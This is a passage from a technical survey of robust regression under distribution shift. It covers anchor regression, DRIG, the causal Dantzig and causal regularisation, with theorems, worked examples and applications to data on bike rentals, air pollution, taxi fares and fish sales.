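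At $\gamma = 1$, the two parts of the error have equal weight and add up to the ordinary squared error, so anchor regression is the same as pooled OLS.

As $\gamma$ grows without limit, the fit comes to depend only on the differences that the anchor predicts. It approaches the fit of instrumental variables regression, a method for estimating causal effects despite hidden confounding. An instrument is a variable that affects the predictors, has no effect on the outcome except through them, and is unrelated to the hidden confounders. The standard procedure, two-stage least squares, regresses the predictors on the instrument and then regresses the outcome on the fitted values. In the gene example, the batch is a valid instrument. The averages of $X$ and $Y$ are both $1$ in one batch and both $-1$ in the other, so the slope is 1. The hidden gene $H$ doesn't distort this slope, because its average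 is the same in both batches.

For finite samples, the family of anchor regression fits coincides with the k-class estimators, which econometricians developed in the 1950s to improve on instrumental variables estimates of causal coefficients. Anchor regression uses the same algebra to predict under shifts.

Two-stage least squares needs at least as many instruments as predictors. With two hospitals and twenty predictors, there is only one difference in averages, and many coefficient vectors give errors with the same average in both hospitals. Anchor regression still converges as $\gamma$ grows, to the one of these vectors with the lowest risk on the training data. With more anchors than predictors, there may be no vector whose errors are uncorrelated with every anchor. The penalty then never reaches zero, and large enough shifts can make the risk of any linear predictor arbitrarily high.

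### The guarantee

The theorem behind the method assumes a linear structural causal model in which the anchor can enter every equation. With the predictors, the outcome and the hidden confounders stacked into one vector $V$, the model is

$$V = BV + \varepsilon + MA.$$

The matrix $B$ contains the effects of the variables on one another, and $M$ contains the effects of the anchors. Neither has to be known. The variables may form feedback loops, provided the equations have a unique solution. The noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of $A$, and both have finite variances.

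A new environment replaces $MA$ by a shift $v = M\delta$, where $\delta$ is constant or random but uncorrelated with the noise. The set of permitted shifts is

$$C^\gamma = \big\{\,v = M\delta \;:\; \mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top] \preceq \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\,\big\}.$$

With a single anchor, this means that the root mean square of $\delta$ is at most $\sqrt\gamma$ times that of the anchor in training. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that for every $b$,

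$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big((\mathrm{Id} - P_A)(Y - b^\top X)\big)^2\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\big(P_A(Y - b^\top X)\big)^2\big] = \sup_{v \in C^\gamma} \mathbb{E}_v\big[(Y - b^\top X)^2\big].$$

The proof solves the structural equations to write the prediction error as $w^\top(\varepsilon + v)$, where the vector $w$ depends on $b$ and $B$. Since the shift $v$ is uncorrelated with the noise $\varepsilon$, the risk is $\mathbb{E}[(w^\top\varepsilon)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(w^\top v)^2]$. The largest value of the second term over $C^\gamma$ is $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[(w^\top MA)^2]$. In the training data, $w^\top MA$ is the part of the error that the anchor predicts. One can therefore estimate the effect of future shifts from the training data without knowing which variables the anchor acts on.

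An anchor, unlike an instrument, may affect the outcome or a hidden confounder directly, because it only has to show how the error responds when the environment changes. An instrument has to isolate the effect of $X$ on $Y$, and any other path from the instrument to $Y$ would distort the estimate. If an anchor does have such direct effects, the fit no longer approaches the causal coefficients as $\gamma$ grows.

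In many applications, we want protection against such shifts. Suppose a bike rental company predicts rentals from temperature, and the training periods differ in humidity, which nobody recorded. Humidity affects both temperature and rentals, so it makes sense to prepare for periods with other levels of humidity. Rothenhäusler and colleagues also discuss predicting a city's economic output from its pollution. If output differs between years for reasons unrelated to heavy industry, the anchor acts on the outcome, and pollution changes as a result.

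A simple version of the pollution example has $Y = A + \varepsilon_Y$ and $X = Y + \varepsilon_X$, where each noise term has variance 1. Pollution has no causal effect on output, so a causal prediction would ignore it and have risk $1 + t^2$ when output shifts by $t$. As $\gamma$ grows, the anchor regression coefficient of $X$ approaches 1. With a coefficient of 1, the risk is 1 for every $t$.

The directions in $C^\gamma$ also limit the protection. If a single anchor raises $X_1$ by 1 and $H$ by 2, the set contains only shifts in which $H$ moves twice as far as $X_1$, however large $\gamma$ is. A second anchor that moves $X_1$ alone would extend the protection to shifts in $X_1$ and $H$ in any proportion. However, including an anchor whose shifts won't recur makes the predictions too cautious.

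Changes in variance don't affect the penalty. If the gene batches differed only in how much $X$ varied, every $b$ would have an average error of zero in each batch, and anchor regression would return the pooled OLS coefficient for every positive $\gamma$.

### The gene example in full

For the gene example, the shrinkage formula given earlier simplifies to

$$b^\gamma = \frac{\gamma + 4}{\gamma + 2}.$$

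Now let a new environment replace the batch effect by a constant shift $t$, so that $X = t + H + \varepsilon_X$. The prediction error of a coefficient $b$ is

$$Y - bX = (1 - b)(t + \varepsilon_X) + (3 - b)H + \varepsilon_Y,$$

and because the three noise variables are independent with variance 1, its risk is

$$(1-b)^2(t^2 + 1) + (3-b)^2 + 1.$$

Only the first term depends on the shift. It vanishes for the causal coefficient, $b = 1$, but the second term is then 4. OLS has $b = 5/3$, which lowers the second term to $16/9$ but adds $\tfrac49 t^2$ to the risk. With $\gamma = 5$ the coefficient is $9/7$ and the risk is $4.02 + 0.082\,t^2$. This is below the OLS risk of $3.22 + 0.444\,t^2$ when $t^2$ is above about 2.2, and below the causal coefficient's risk of 5 when $t^2$ is below about 12, which matches the range found earlier.

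The theorem's guarantee for $\gamma = 5$ covers shifts of up to $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$. Over this range, anchor regression has a largest risk of 4.43, lower than any other linear predictor, while OLS reaches 5.44. When the new batches resemble the old ones, with $t = \pm1$, this protection raises the risk from 3.67 to 4.10, or by about 12%.

In the second example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the batches shift the hidden gene $H$ instead of $X$, and the new environment shifts $H$ by $t$. The coefficient, which approaches 3 in this case, is $(3\gamma + 4)/(\gamma + 2)$. The risk of a coefficient $b$ is

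$$(3-b)^2(t^2+1) + (1-b)^2 + 1,$$

which is the earlier formula with 1 and 3 exchanged. The new coefficient equals 4 minus the old one for each $\gamma$, so anchor regression has exactly the same risks in both examples. The risk of the causal coefficient, however, is now $5 + 4t^2$, which exceeds that of OLS at every size of shift.

| Shift $t$ | $\gamma = 0$ | $\gamma = 1$ (OLS) | $\gamma = 5$ | $\gamma \to \infty$ | Causal, shift in $X$ | Causal, shift in $H$ |
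|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 7.00 | 5.00 | 4.35 | 5 | 5 | 21 |
| 3 | 12.00 | 7.22 | 4.76 | 5 | 5 | 41 |
| 4 | 19.00 | 10.33 | 5.33 | 5 | 5 | 69 |

An analyst can use anchor regression without knowing which of the two models is correct, because the batch averages show how $Y$ moves with $X$ when the environment changes. But the new shift must be of the same kind as those in training.

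### Choosing the penalty

The theorem gives the $\gamma$ that suits a given size of shift, but analysts rarely know that size. A second result from Rothenhäusler and colleagues lets them choose $\gamma$ from a probability instead, and it needs no causal model. Suppose each environment, including the new one, shifts the averages by a random draw from the same normal distribution with mean zero, and nothing else changes. The risk in the new environment is then also random, and its $\alpha$-quantile equals the anchor regression objective with $\gamma$ set to the $\alpha$-quantile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Setting $\gamma = 2.71$ therefore minimises the 90% quantile, which is the level that the risk stays below in nine out of ten new environments. For the 95% quantile, $\gamma$ is 3.84. Pooled OLS, with $\gamma = 1$, minimises the quantile at about 68%.

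Real shifts needn't be normally distributed, so Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend choosing $\gamma$ by cross-validation. This means leaving out whole environments, computing the chosen quantile of their risks for several values of $\gamma$, and picking the $\gamma$ that gives the lowest quantile. They tried this on 17,379 hourly counts of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., predicting the square root of the count from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed. They treated each day as an environment and used each of five consecutive blocks of time once as test data.

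For the 90% quantile of the daily errors, the best $\gamma$ was about 2, which made the quantile about 10% lower than with OLS. For the 5% quantile, which describes the easiest days, the best value was about 0.35. The stronger penalty reduced errors on bad days and increased them slightly on good ones, as the theory predicts. The 10% is probably somewhat optimistic, since the same held-out blocks were used to choose $\gamma$ and to measure the gain.

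It is also useful to compare the fits at the two ends of the path, $\gamma = 0$ and $\gamma \to \infty$. If they agree, all the fits in between, including OLS, are the same, so the penalty cannot improve on OLS. If some choice of coefficients completely removes the anchors' influence on the error, the risk of this common fit also stays constant under any shift in the anchors' directions. Under stronger conditions, including no feedback loops and an anchor acting on every predictor, the coefficients are also causal.

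Rothenhäusler and colleagues applied a weaker form of this check to gene activity in 13 human tissues. For each of 200 target genes, they ranked the other genes by their smallest absolute coefficient as $\gamma$ ran from 0 to 1. The top associations from one tissue reappeared in other tissues more often than the lasso's did. Recurring associations don't mean that the predictions carried over, however. A lasso explained an average of 37% of the variance in new data from the same tissue, but predicted other tissues slightly worse than a constant would have.

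### When only a proxy for the anchor is available

Sometimes the variable that drives the differences is missing from the data. Smoking habits and socioeconomic status affect both a patient's current health and later outcomes, and they vary between regions, but a hospital may measure them only with a rough questionnaire. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (Oberst, Thams and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when such a noisy proxy $W$ replaces the anchor.

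Let $\rho$ be the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the anchor. With one anchor and one proxy, the guarantee for a nominal penalty $\gamma$ covers mean squared shifts up to

$$1 + (\gamma - 1)\,\rho$$

times the anchor's variance, instead of $\gamma$ times. With $\rho = 0.4$, a penalty of 6 therefore protects only as much as a penalty of 3 on the true anchor, and for a very noisy proxy the guarantee shrinks to that of OLS. If $\rho$ were known, one could raise $\gamma$ to compensate, but the data on predictors, outcome and proxy don't determine it. With several anchors, noise can also change the shape of the protected set, and no single value of $\gamma$ restores it.

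A second proxy $Z$ solves the problem if its noise is independent of the noise in $W$. Write $r$ for the prediction error. With one anchor, the penalty terms are

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[rW]^2}{\mathbb{E}[W^2]} \;\;\text{(one proxy)}, \qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[rW]\,\mathbb{E}[rZ]}{\mathbb{E}[WZ]} \;\;\text{(two proxies)}.$$

The noise in $W$ inflates $\mathbb{E}[W^2]$, which weakens the penalty, but it drops out of $\mathbb{E}[WZ]$ because the two proxies have only the anchor in common. Oberst and colleagues prove that the two-proxy penalty restores the full guarantee. With several anchors, each proxy must respond to every direction in which the anchors vary, so one proxy for smoking and another for income would not be enough.

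In one simulation, one anchor acted on causes of the outcome and another acted on effects of the outcome. The proxies for the second anchor were much noisier. This noise made the effects look more stable than they were, and the single-proxy method gave them more weight than the two-proxy method did.

Oberst and colleagues also show how to use knowledge about the coming shift. If the anchor's mean and covariance in the new environment are known, the analyst can minimise the expected risk there directly, instead of preparing for shifts of equal relative size in every direction. When the anchor's new value is known exactly, this amounts to OLS with the anchor as an extra predictor.

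One experiment applied these methods to hourly readings of fine-particle air pollution in five Chinese cities. Each model trained on three seasons and predicted the fourth, for 20 tests in total. Temperature served as a proxy and was unavailable at prediction time. Cross-validation on the training seasons chose no extra penalty in 11 tests, which gave plain OLS. In the other nine it chose the strongest penalty available, equivalent to $\gamma = 41$.

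In those nine tests, the average squared error fell from 0.537 with OLS to 0.531 with anchor regression, which had the lower error in six. The targeted version, which used the mean and variance of temperature in the test season, reached 0.525 and beat OLS in eight. These gains of 1% and 2% are small, but the error never rose by more than 0.006 with anchor regression or 0.001 with the targeted version. Replacing temperature with an artificially noisier copy with $\rho = 0.9$ left the average error of anchor regression at 0.531, with or without the two-proxy correction, so the test gives little evidence of how much the correction helps with poor proxies.

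### Other kinds of outcome

*Distributional anchor regression* (Kook, Sick and Bühlmann, 2022) extends the method to outcomes that squared error doesn't suit. These include censored outcomes, as when a study records only that a patient was still alive when it ended, and ordered outcomes, such as pain rated on a scale from "none" to "severe". The models describe the whole distribution of the outcome given the predictors, and the negative log-likelihood replaces the squared error.

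The prediction error isn't defined for a patient whose survival time is unknown, so the penalty has to use a substitute. Kook and colleagues use the score residual, which is the derivative of a case's log-likelihood with respect to a constant added to the model's linear predictor. For a linear model with normal noise, the score residual is proportional to the prediction error. The penalty pushes the correlation between score residuals and anchors towards zero, just as anchor regression does with prediction errors.

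The guarantee changes because the exact worst-case formula depends on using squared error. Kook and colleagues instead derive results on the invariance of the score residuals and on when the method recovers causal coefficients if the anchors are valid instruments. A model with nearly invariant residuals may predict well after a shift, but the penalty's value doesn't show how large the worst-case loss will be.

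The exact guarantee extends to several outcomes at once. In *Out-of-distribution robustness for multivariate analysis via causal regularisation*, Durand, Varando and colleagues (2024) start by bounding the covariance matrix of all predictors and outcomes in the shifted environment by the training covariance matrix plus $\gamma - 1$ times the part that the anchor predicts. This gives a worst-case guarantee for any loss that is linear in the covariance matrix and never falls when that matrix grows, such as least squares with many outcomes. They apply the approach to problems in climate science.

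### Rare but large shifts

To cover rare shifts without a very large $\gamma$, Londschien averages the penalty over only the worst environments, as mentioned earlier. The average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), and the quantity to minimise is

$$\sum_e w_e\,\sigma_e^2(b) + \gamma \max_q \Big\{\sum_e q_e\,\mu_e(b)^2 \;:\; \sum_e q_e = 1,\; 0 \le q_e \le \frac{w_e}{\alpha}\Big\}.$$

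Taking the maximum shifts weight towards the environments with the largest average errors, but can't multiply any environment's weight by more than $1/\alpha$. When $\alpha = 1$, the weights can't change, so the result is ordinary anchor regression.

Londschien proves that this objective again equals a worst-case risk. Ordinary anchor regression protects against an ellipsoid of shifts, while CVaR anchor regression protects against the union of the ellipsoids for all permitted weightings. If $\alpha$ is no larger than the smallest environment's share, this union is the convex hull of the training shifts and their mirror images, scaled by $\sqrt\gamma$. With $\gamma = 1$, this set includes every training shift.

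In the earlier example, common shifts have size 1 in $X_1$ and rare shifts have size 3 in $X_2$. Ordinary anchor regression requires a circle of radius 3 to cover the rare shifts. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the CVaR version covers a diamond that extends to 1 along the first axis and to 3 along the second. The risks below are calculated from the model's formulas. In this model, $Y$ also has more noise in the common environments.

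| Method | Coefficients | Risk, common environments | Risk, rare environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled OLS | (0.34, 0.34) | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma = 4$ | (0.18, 0.18) | 3.45 | 2.70 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma = 10$ | (0.09, 0.09) | 3.68 | 2.74 |
| CVaR, $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.1$ | (0.41, 0.14) | 3.45 | 2.45 |

The CVaR version has lower risk than anchor regression with $\gamma = 10$ in both kinds of environment, because it shrinks the coefficient of $X_2$ while keeping most of the information in $X_1$. OLS still has the lowest risk in the common environments, which supply 90% of the data.

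The penalty acts only on average errors, so noisy outcomes alone don't give an environment more weight, as they do in methods that minimise the largest total risk over environments. Londschien also shows that the guarantee, including the one for ordinary anchor regression, holds when noise levels differ between environments, as long as the noise is uncorrelated with the anchor. But the guarantee then applies to the average noise level, so the risk in a noisy environment can exceed the stated worst case even if the protected set includes that environment's shift.

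The benefit of the CVaR version depends on the shifts being irregular. If they follow a normal distribution, or any other distribution with elliptical contours, the CVaR version with a given $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ has the same solution as ordinary anchor regression with a larger $\gamma$. For normal shifts and $\alpha = 0.1$, the equivalent $\gamma$ is about 4.4 times as large. Ordinary anchor regression is then the better choice because its estimates vary less from sample to sample. In simulations of three models with irregular shifts or a curved relation between $X$ and $Y$, a smaller $\alpha$ lowered both the median and the 90th percentile of the test risk when there were at least 1,000 cases. With fewer cases, a smaller $\alpha$ sometimes raised the risk in one of the models.

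Londschien also tested the method on New York taxi fares. The models were trained on about 6 million trips from July 2019, with the 261 pickup zones as environments, and predicted the logarithm of the total amount paid for about 200,000 trips in April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. For linear models, boosted decision trees and neural networks, lowering $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ together reduced the average error in the worst tenth of the zones while keeping the overall average similar. Londschien matched the fits by their average error in April 2020, which nobody could have known in July 2019, so the comparison shows that better settings exist but not that an analyst would have found them in advance.

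## DRIG and causal regularisation: using changes in variance too

Anchor regression uses only differences in averages. With two environments, even an unlimited penalty therefore imposes only one condition on the coefficients, that the average error is the same in both. If the outcome and two predictors are all 1 higher on average in one laboratory than in the other, the coefficients $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(5,-4)$ all meet this condition. Berarducci and colleagues simulated a case of this kind, in which $X_1$ causes $Y$, $Y$ causes $X_2$, and each environment shifts a different predictor. With the environment's label as the anchor, anchor regression did not approach the causal coefficients $(1,0)$ even with an unlimited penalty.

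Two environments usually differ in their variances and correlations too. The differences in expected products give one equation per predictor, which can be enough to determine every coefficient.

### DRIG and its reference environment

*Causality-oriented robustness* builds such a method, DRIG, which stands for distributional robustness via invariant gradients. It minimises

$$\min_{e} R_e(b) + \gamma \sum_e w_e\Big(R_e(b) - \min_{e'} R_{e'}(b)\Big).$$

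The first term is the lowest risk among the training environments, and the second penalises the average amount by which the environments' risks exceed it. The main guarantee requires a reference environment 0 with $M_0 \preceq M_e$ for every $e$. Environment 0 then has the lowest risk for every $b$, so the objective is the penalised risk $R_0(b) + \gamma\,(b,-1)D(b,-1)^\top$ derived earlier.

This requirement is strict because every linear combination of the variables, including the outcome, must have its smallest mean square in the reference environment. An experiment that holds a gene at its usual level violates the requirement, because the gene then varies less than in the control runs. Analysts can check the requirement, up to sampling error, by looking for negative eigenvalues in $M_e - M_0$.

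The exact guarantee also holds under weaker conditions that allow several mildly perturbed environments in place of a single reference. *Causality-oriented robustness* reports that these conditions held in 3,480 of 10,000 randomly generated sets of three environments, none of which contained a proper reference. Each set was built to contain two mildly perturbed environments and one strongly perturbed one, so the share could be lower in real data. If the conditions only nearly hold, the worst-case risk increases by an amount at most proportional to $\gamma$, which is another reason not to choose a huge penalty.

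The method's name refers to the condition that the penalty enforces. The gradient of the risk is $2(G_e b - Z_e)$, or $-2$ times the expected product of the predictors and the prediction error. Gradient invariance means that

$$\sum_e w_e \nabla R_e(b) = \nabla R_0(b), \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad G_D\, b = Z_D.$$

The errors may therefore be correlated with the predictors, as under hidden confounding, provided the expected products are on average the same as in the reference environment. With more than two environments, the gradients can differ between environments if the differences cancel out. This makes the condition easier to satisfy, but a fit that satisfies it may be unstable in individual environments.

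### Why the protected set is larger

Let $\Sigma_e$ be the second-moment matrix of the noise in environment $e$, including any interventions. The theorem for DRIG assumes that a new environment keeps the structural equations and replaces the noise by some $v$. DRIG then minimises the worst-case risk over all $v$ with

$$\mathbb{E}[vv^\top] \preceq \Sigma_0 + \gamma \sum_e w_e(\Sigma_e - \Sigma_0).$$

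To compare this with anchor regression, suppose that each intervention adds an independent random amount with mean $\mu_e$ and covariance matrix $V_e$. The upper limits on $\mathbb{E}[vv^\top]$ are then

$$\Sigma_0 + \sum_e w_e\big(\gamma\,\mu_e\mu_e^\top + \gamma\,V_e\big) \;\;\text{(DRIG)}, \qquad \Sigma_0 + \sum_e w_e\big(\gamma\,\mu_e\mu_e^\top + V_e\big) \;\;\text{(anchor)}.$$

Anchor regression multiplies only the shifts in averages by $\gamma$, while DRIG also multiplies the added variance. DRIG's limit minus anchor regression's is $(\gamma - 1)\sum_e w_e V_e$, which is positive semidefinite for $\gamma \ge 1$, so DRIG's set contains anchor regression's. If every intervention adds a fixed amount, all $V_e$ are zero and the two methods have the same objective.

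Both formulas measure averages relative to those of the reference environment. If one centres the pooled data instead, two environments of equal size appear to shift in opposite directions, each by half the difference between their averages. Anchor regression then needs twice the $\gamma$ to give the same fit.

### A worked example

The covariate-intervened example from *Causality-oriented robustness*, mentioned earlier for its threshold, shows the benefits and drawbacks of the larger set. In both environments, $Y = 2X + \varepsilon_Y$. In the reference environment, $X = \varepsilon_X$. The two noise terms each have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.5. The other environment adds an independent normal intervention with mean 0.5 and variance 1 to $X$. The intervention's mean square is $0.25 + 1 = 1.25$, and the change in variance accounts for four fifths of it.

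With equal weights, the fits are

$$b_{\text{DRIG}} = 2 + \frac{0.5}{1 + 0.625\,\gamma}, \qquad b_{\text{anchor}} = 2 + \frac{0.5}{1.5 + 0.125\,\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 5$, DRIG gives a coefficient of 2.12 and anchor regression gives 2.24, while pooled OLS gives 2.31. Both DRIG and anchor regression approach the causal coefficient of 2 as $\gamma$ grows, but anchor regression only reaches 2.12 at $\gamma = 21$. The table gives the risk when a new environment adds $1.25\alpha$ to the mean square of $X$, so $\alpha = 1$ matches the shifted training environment.

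| $\alpha$ | Reference OLS | Pooled OLS | Anchor, $\gamma = 5$ | DRIG, $\gamma = 5$ | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.06 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 1.38 | 1.17 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.88 | 1.97 | 1.51 | 1.08 | 1 |

DRIG has a lower risk than anchor regression once $\alpha$ exceeds about 1.4, and a lower risk than the causal coefficient until $\alpha$ reaches 5.8. For smaller shifts, anchor regression does better because its penalty is effectively weaker. With one predictor, the two methods' coefficients pass through the same values as $\gamma$ changes, but at different rates, so a well-chosen $\gamma$ would remove the difference. With several predictors, the coefficients can change in different directions.

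### The causal Dantzig

Some years before DRIG, Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2017), in *Causal Dantzig*, had used differences in second moments to estimate causal coefficients. They gave the name inner-product invariance to the property used earlier, that $\mathbb{E}[X^e(Y^e - \beta^\top X^e)]$ is the same in every environment if interventions only add independent shifts or noise to the predictors. For two environments it means that $Z_1 - G_1\beta = Z_2 - G_2\beta$, and rearranging gives

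$$G_\Delta\,\beta = Z_\Delta, \qquad G_\Delta = G_1 - G_2, \quad Z_\Delta = Z_1 - Z_2.$$

The causal Dantzig estimator solves this equation with sample moments. It has the same form as OLS, with differences of moments in place of the moments. When there are more predictors than cases, another version picks the solution with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients among those that nearly satisfy the equation. This version is related to the Dantzig selector, a method for sparse regression.

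One of their examples has three predictors and no differences in averages at all:

$$X_2 = H + \sigma\varepsilon_2, \quad Y = X_2 + H + \varepsilon_Y, \quad X_1 = Y + X_2 + \sigma\varepsilon_1, \quad X_3 = X_1 + H + \sigma\varepsilon_3.$$

All noise terms and the hidden $H$ have variance 1, and $\sigma^2$ is 1 in one environment and 4 in the other. Only $X_2$ is a cause of $Y$, so the causal coefficients are $(0, 1, 0)$. Subtracting the moments of the first environment from those of the second gives

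$$G_\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 15 & 6 & 15\\ 6 & 3 & 6\\ 15 & 6 & 18\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Z_\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 6\\3\\6\end{pmatrix},$$

and the vector $(0,1,0)$ is the only solution. With 1,000 cases per environment, Rothenhäusler and colleagues estimated $(-0.04, 1.00, 0.03)$. Anchor regression on the environment's label would return pooled OLS for every positive $\gamma$, which with unlimited data is $(0.25, 0.37, 0.14)$.

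The causal coefficients do not always predict better than the alternatives. If $\sigma^2 = s$ in a new environment, pooled OLS has risk $0.50 + 0.18\,s$ and the causal coefficients have risk 2, so pooled OLS is better until $s$ reaches about 8, twice the largest value in training. DRIG with $\gamma = 5$ gives the coefficients $(0.10, 0.73, 0.08)$ and has risk $1.13 + 0.04\,s$. It has lower risk than pooled OLS when $s$ exceeds 4.4, and lower risk than the causal coefficients until $s$ reaches about 20.

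Taking differences also removes the effect of measurement error in the predictors, provided the error has the same distribution in every environment. Such error adds the same amount to $G_1$ and $G_2$, so it cancels in $G_\Delta$. In OLS with a single predictor, it biases the coefficient towards zero. Removing this bias helps when estimating causal effects, but the OLS coefficient may predict better from equally noisy measurements, unless the predictors shift a lot.

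### When the infinite-penalty limit is causal

With two environments, DRIG approaches the causal Dantzig as $\gamma$ grows, because the penalty outweighs the rest of the objective and is minimised where $G_D b = Z_D$. If this equation has many solutions, DRIG approaches the one with the lowest risk in the reference environment.

This robust limit equals the causal coefficients if interventions act on every predictor but not on the outcome or any hidden confounder. More precisely, Rothenhäusler and colleagues assume one environment without interventions and, in each of the others, interventions that are not exact linear functions of one another. The data then determine the causal coefficients if and only if every predictor is intervened on in at least one environment. A single perturbed environment can be enough if it adds independent noise to all predictors, whereas instrumental variables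 regression on environment labels needs at least one more environment than there are predictors.

If some predictors never receive an intervention, the limit can differ from the causal coefficients but still be robust. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that every solution of their equations has the same error distribution in all training environments. The distribution also stays the same in new environments, however strong the interventions, as long as they act only on predictors that received an intervention in training.

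Interventions on the outcome cause a different kind of bias. The limit is then $\beta + G_D^{-1}c$, where $c$ is again the average change in $\mathbb{E}[X(Y - \beta^\top X)]$ from the reference environment. *Causality-oriented robustness* traces $c$ to two sources. The shifts in the predictors can be correlated with the shift in the outcome, which happens when the environments change a hidden confounder. The outcome can also affect some of the predictors, so that a shift in $Y$ shifts them too.

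A symptom $Z = Y + \eta$ illustrates the second source. Suppose that the environments add independent shifts with mean squares $v_Y$ to the disease severity $Y$ and $v_Z$ to the symptom. The causal coefficient of $Z$ is zero, since the symptom does not cause the disease, but the robust limit is

$$\frac{v_Y}{v_Y + v_Z}.$$

With $v_Y = 1$ and $v_Z = 9$ this is 0.1, and with equal shifts it is 0.5. The limit gets closer to the causal value as the interventions on the predictors become stronger relative to those on the outcome. *Causality-oriented robustness* proves a bound of this form for larger systems, including systems with hidden confounders whose effects spread thinly over many variables.

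A causal limit may also fail to be robust. If the environments shift $Y$ independently of the predictors and $Y$ affects none of them, then $c = 0$ and the limit is causal. But the predictors contain no information about the shift in $Y$, so the worst-case risk of every linear predictor grows without bound as $\gamma$ increases.

### Adapting to a new environment

Predictors often arrive before outcomes. A hospital that wants to forecast heart rates two days after admission has new patients' measurements at once and their later heart rates only after a delay. DRIG-A, an extension from *Causality-oriented robustness*, uses such data to choose $\gamma$ and the environment weights. It looks for non-negative numbers $a_e$ that bring

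$$M_0 + \sum_e a_e\,(M_e - M_0)$$

as close as possible to the second-moment matrix estimated in the new environment. The entries that involve the outcome count in proportion to the number of known outcomes, so the method can run on predictors alone.

In the one-predictor example above, suppose $X$ has a mean square of 6 in the new environment. The matching weight is 4, since $1 + 4 \times 1.25 = 6$, which gives a coefficient of 2.08. This is the best coefficient in that environment if only $X$ has shifted. If a change in a hidden confounder had raised the mean square to 6 instead, the best coefficient would be different, but the predictor data would look the same.

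DRIG-A+ replaces the single number $\gamma$ by a matrix $\Gamma_x$ for the predictors and a number $\gamma_y$ for the outcome:

$$b = (G_0 + \Gamma_x G_D \Gamma_x)^{-1}(Z_0 + \gamma_y \Gamma_x Z_D).$$

It chooses $\Gamma_x$ so that the first bracket equals the predictors' second-moment matrix in the new environment, and then uses known outcomes only to estimate $\gamma_y$. This works if $G_D$ is invertible and the new environment varies at least as much as the reference in every direction. With the extra flexibility, the estimated coefficients can differ from the causal ones even when the data determine the causal ones.

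Under some technical conditions, DRIG-A+ has a lower expected risk than OLS fitted to the new environment's data if there are enough cases without outcomes and few enough with them. The theorem doesn't specify how few, or how large the gain is. It also compares DRIG-A+ only with OLS fitted to a handful of cases, a weak competitor, and not with pooled OLS on the training environments.

### Causal regularisation

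Kania and Wit wanted a regularised version of the causal Dantzig that has explicit guarantees on prediction risk and doesn't require the predictors to shift in every direction. They assume a linear structural causal model, one unshifted environment, one shifted environment and no intervention on the outcome. With $R_1$ for the risk in the shifted environment, causal regularisation minimises

$$\tfrac12\big(R_1(b) + R_0(b)\big) + \tfrac{\kappa}{2}\big(R_1(b) - R_0(b)\big).$$

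Collecting terms turns this into the DRIG objective for two equally weighted environments, with $\gamma = 1 + \kappa$. The path runs from pooled OLS at $\kappa = 0$ to the causal Dantzig. DRIG extends the idea to more environments and to interventions on the outcome.

Kania and Wit choose $\kappa$ by cross-validation, minimising the absolute difference between the two risks in held-out data. With unlimited data, this difference is smallest at the causal Dantzig, so the procedure favours protection against arbitrarily strong shifts. It selects a smaller penalty only because of sampling error. The chosen value therefore doesn't predict how far the next environment will shift, and it can be much too cautious if that shift is moderate.

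They tested the method on daily sales at New York's Fulton fish market, predicting the logarithm of the quantity sold from the logarithm of the price. The two environments were stormy and fair days, since storms change the supply of fish and therefore the price. After training on Mondays, Tuesdays and Thursdays, causal regularisation had a lower risk than the causal Dantzig, which corresponds to an infinite penalty, in each of 1,000 resamples of the Wednesdays. These resamples all come from one small test set, and the comparison did not include OLS, so it doesn't show whether a finite penalty is better than no penalty.

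### Dropping the reference environment

Often neither of two environments is the milder one. Suppose that two uncorrelated predictors have mean squares of 3 and 1 in one hospital and 1 and 3 in another. Then $G_\Delta$ has the entries 2 and $-2$ on its diagonal. If $b^*$ solves $G_\Delta b^* = Z_\Delta$, the risk difference is

$$R_1(b) - R_2(b) = \text{constant} + 2(b_1 - b^*_1)^2 - 2(b_2 - b^*_2)^2.$$

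This surface is a saddle. Adding a multiple of it to the average risk rewards coefficients that predict badly in the second hospital. The objective has no minimum when $\kappa$ exceeds 2.

Berarducci and colleagues keep the point $b^*$ and turn the saddle into a bowl. They write $G_\Delta = V\Lambda V^\top$, where $\Lambda$ contains the eigenvalues, and replace these by their absolute values to get $G_\Delta^+ = V|\Lambda|V^\top$. The new penalty, $(b - b^*)^\top G_\Delta^+ (b - b^*)$, is never negative and is zero at $b^*$. A large difference between the environments now counts as a reason for caution whichever of them varies more. On their scale, where $\gamma = 0$ is pooled OLS, the estimator is

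$$b_\gamma = \big(G_1 + G_2 + \gamma\,G_\Delta^+\big)^{-1}\big(Z_1 + Z_2 + \gamma\,G_\Delta^+ b^*\big).$$

In the example, each predictor has an average mean square of 2, and the penalty adds $\gamma$ to it. With $\gamma = 1$, the fit is suited to a hospital where each predictor has a mean square of 3, the larger of its training values.

The corresponding guarantee is

$$\max_{M \,\preceq\, \frac12(M_1 + M_2) + \frac{\gamma}{2} M_\Delta^+} (b,-1)M(b,-1)^\top = \tfrac12\big(R_1(b) + R_2(b)\big) + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}(b - b^*)^\top G_\Delta^+ (b - b^*),$$

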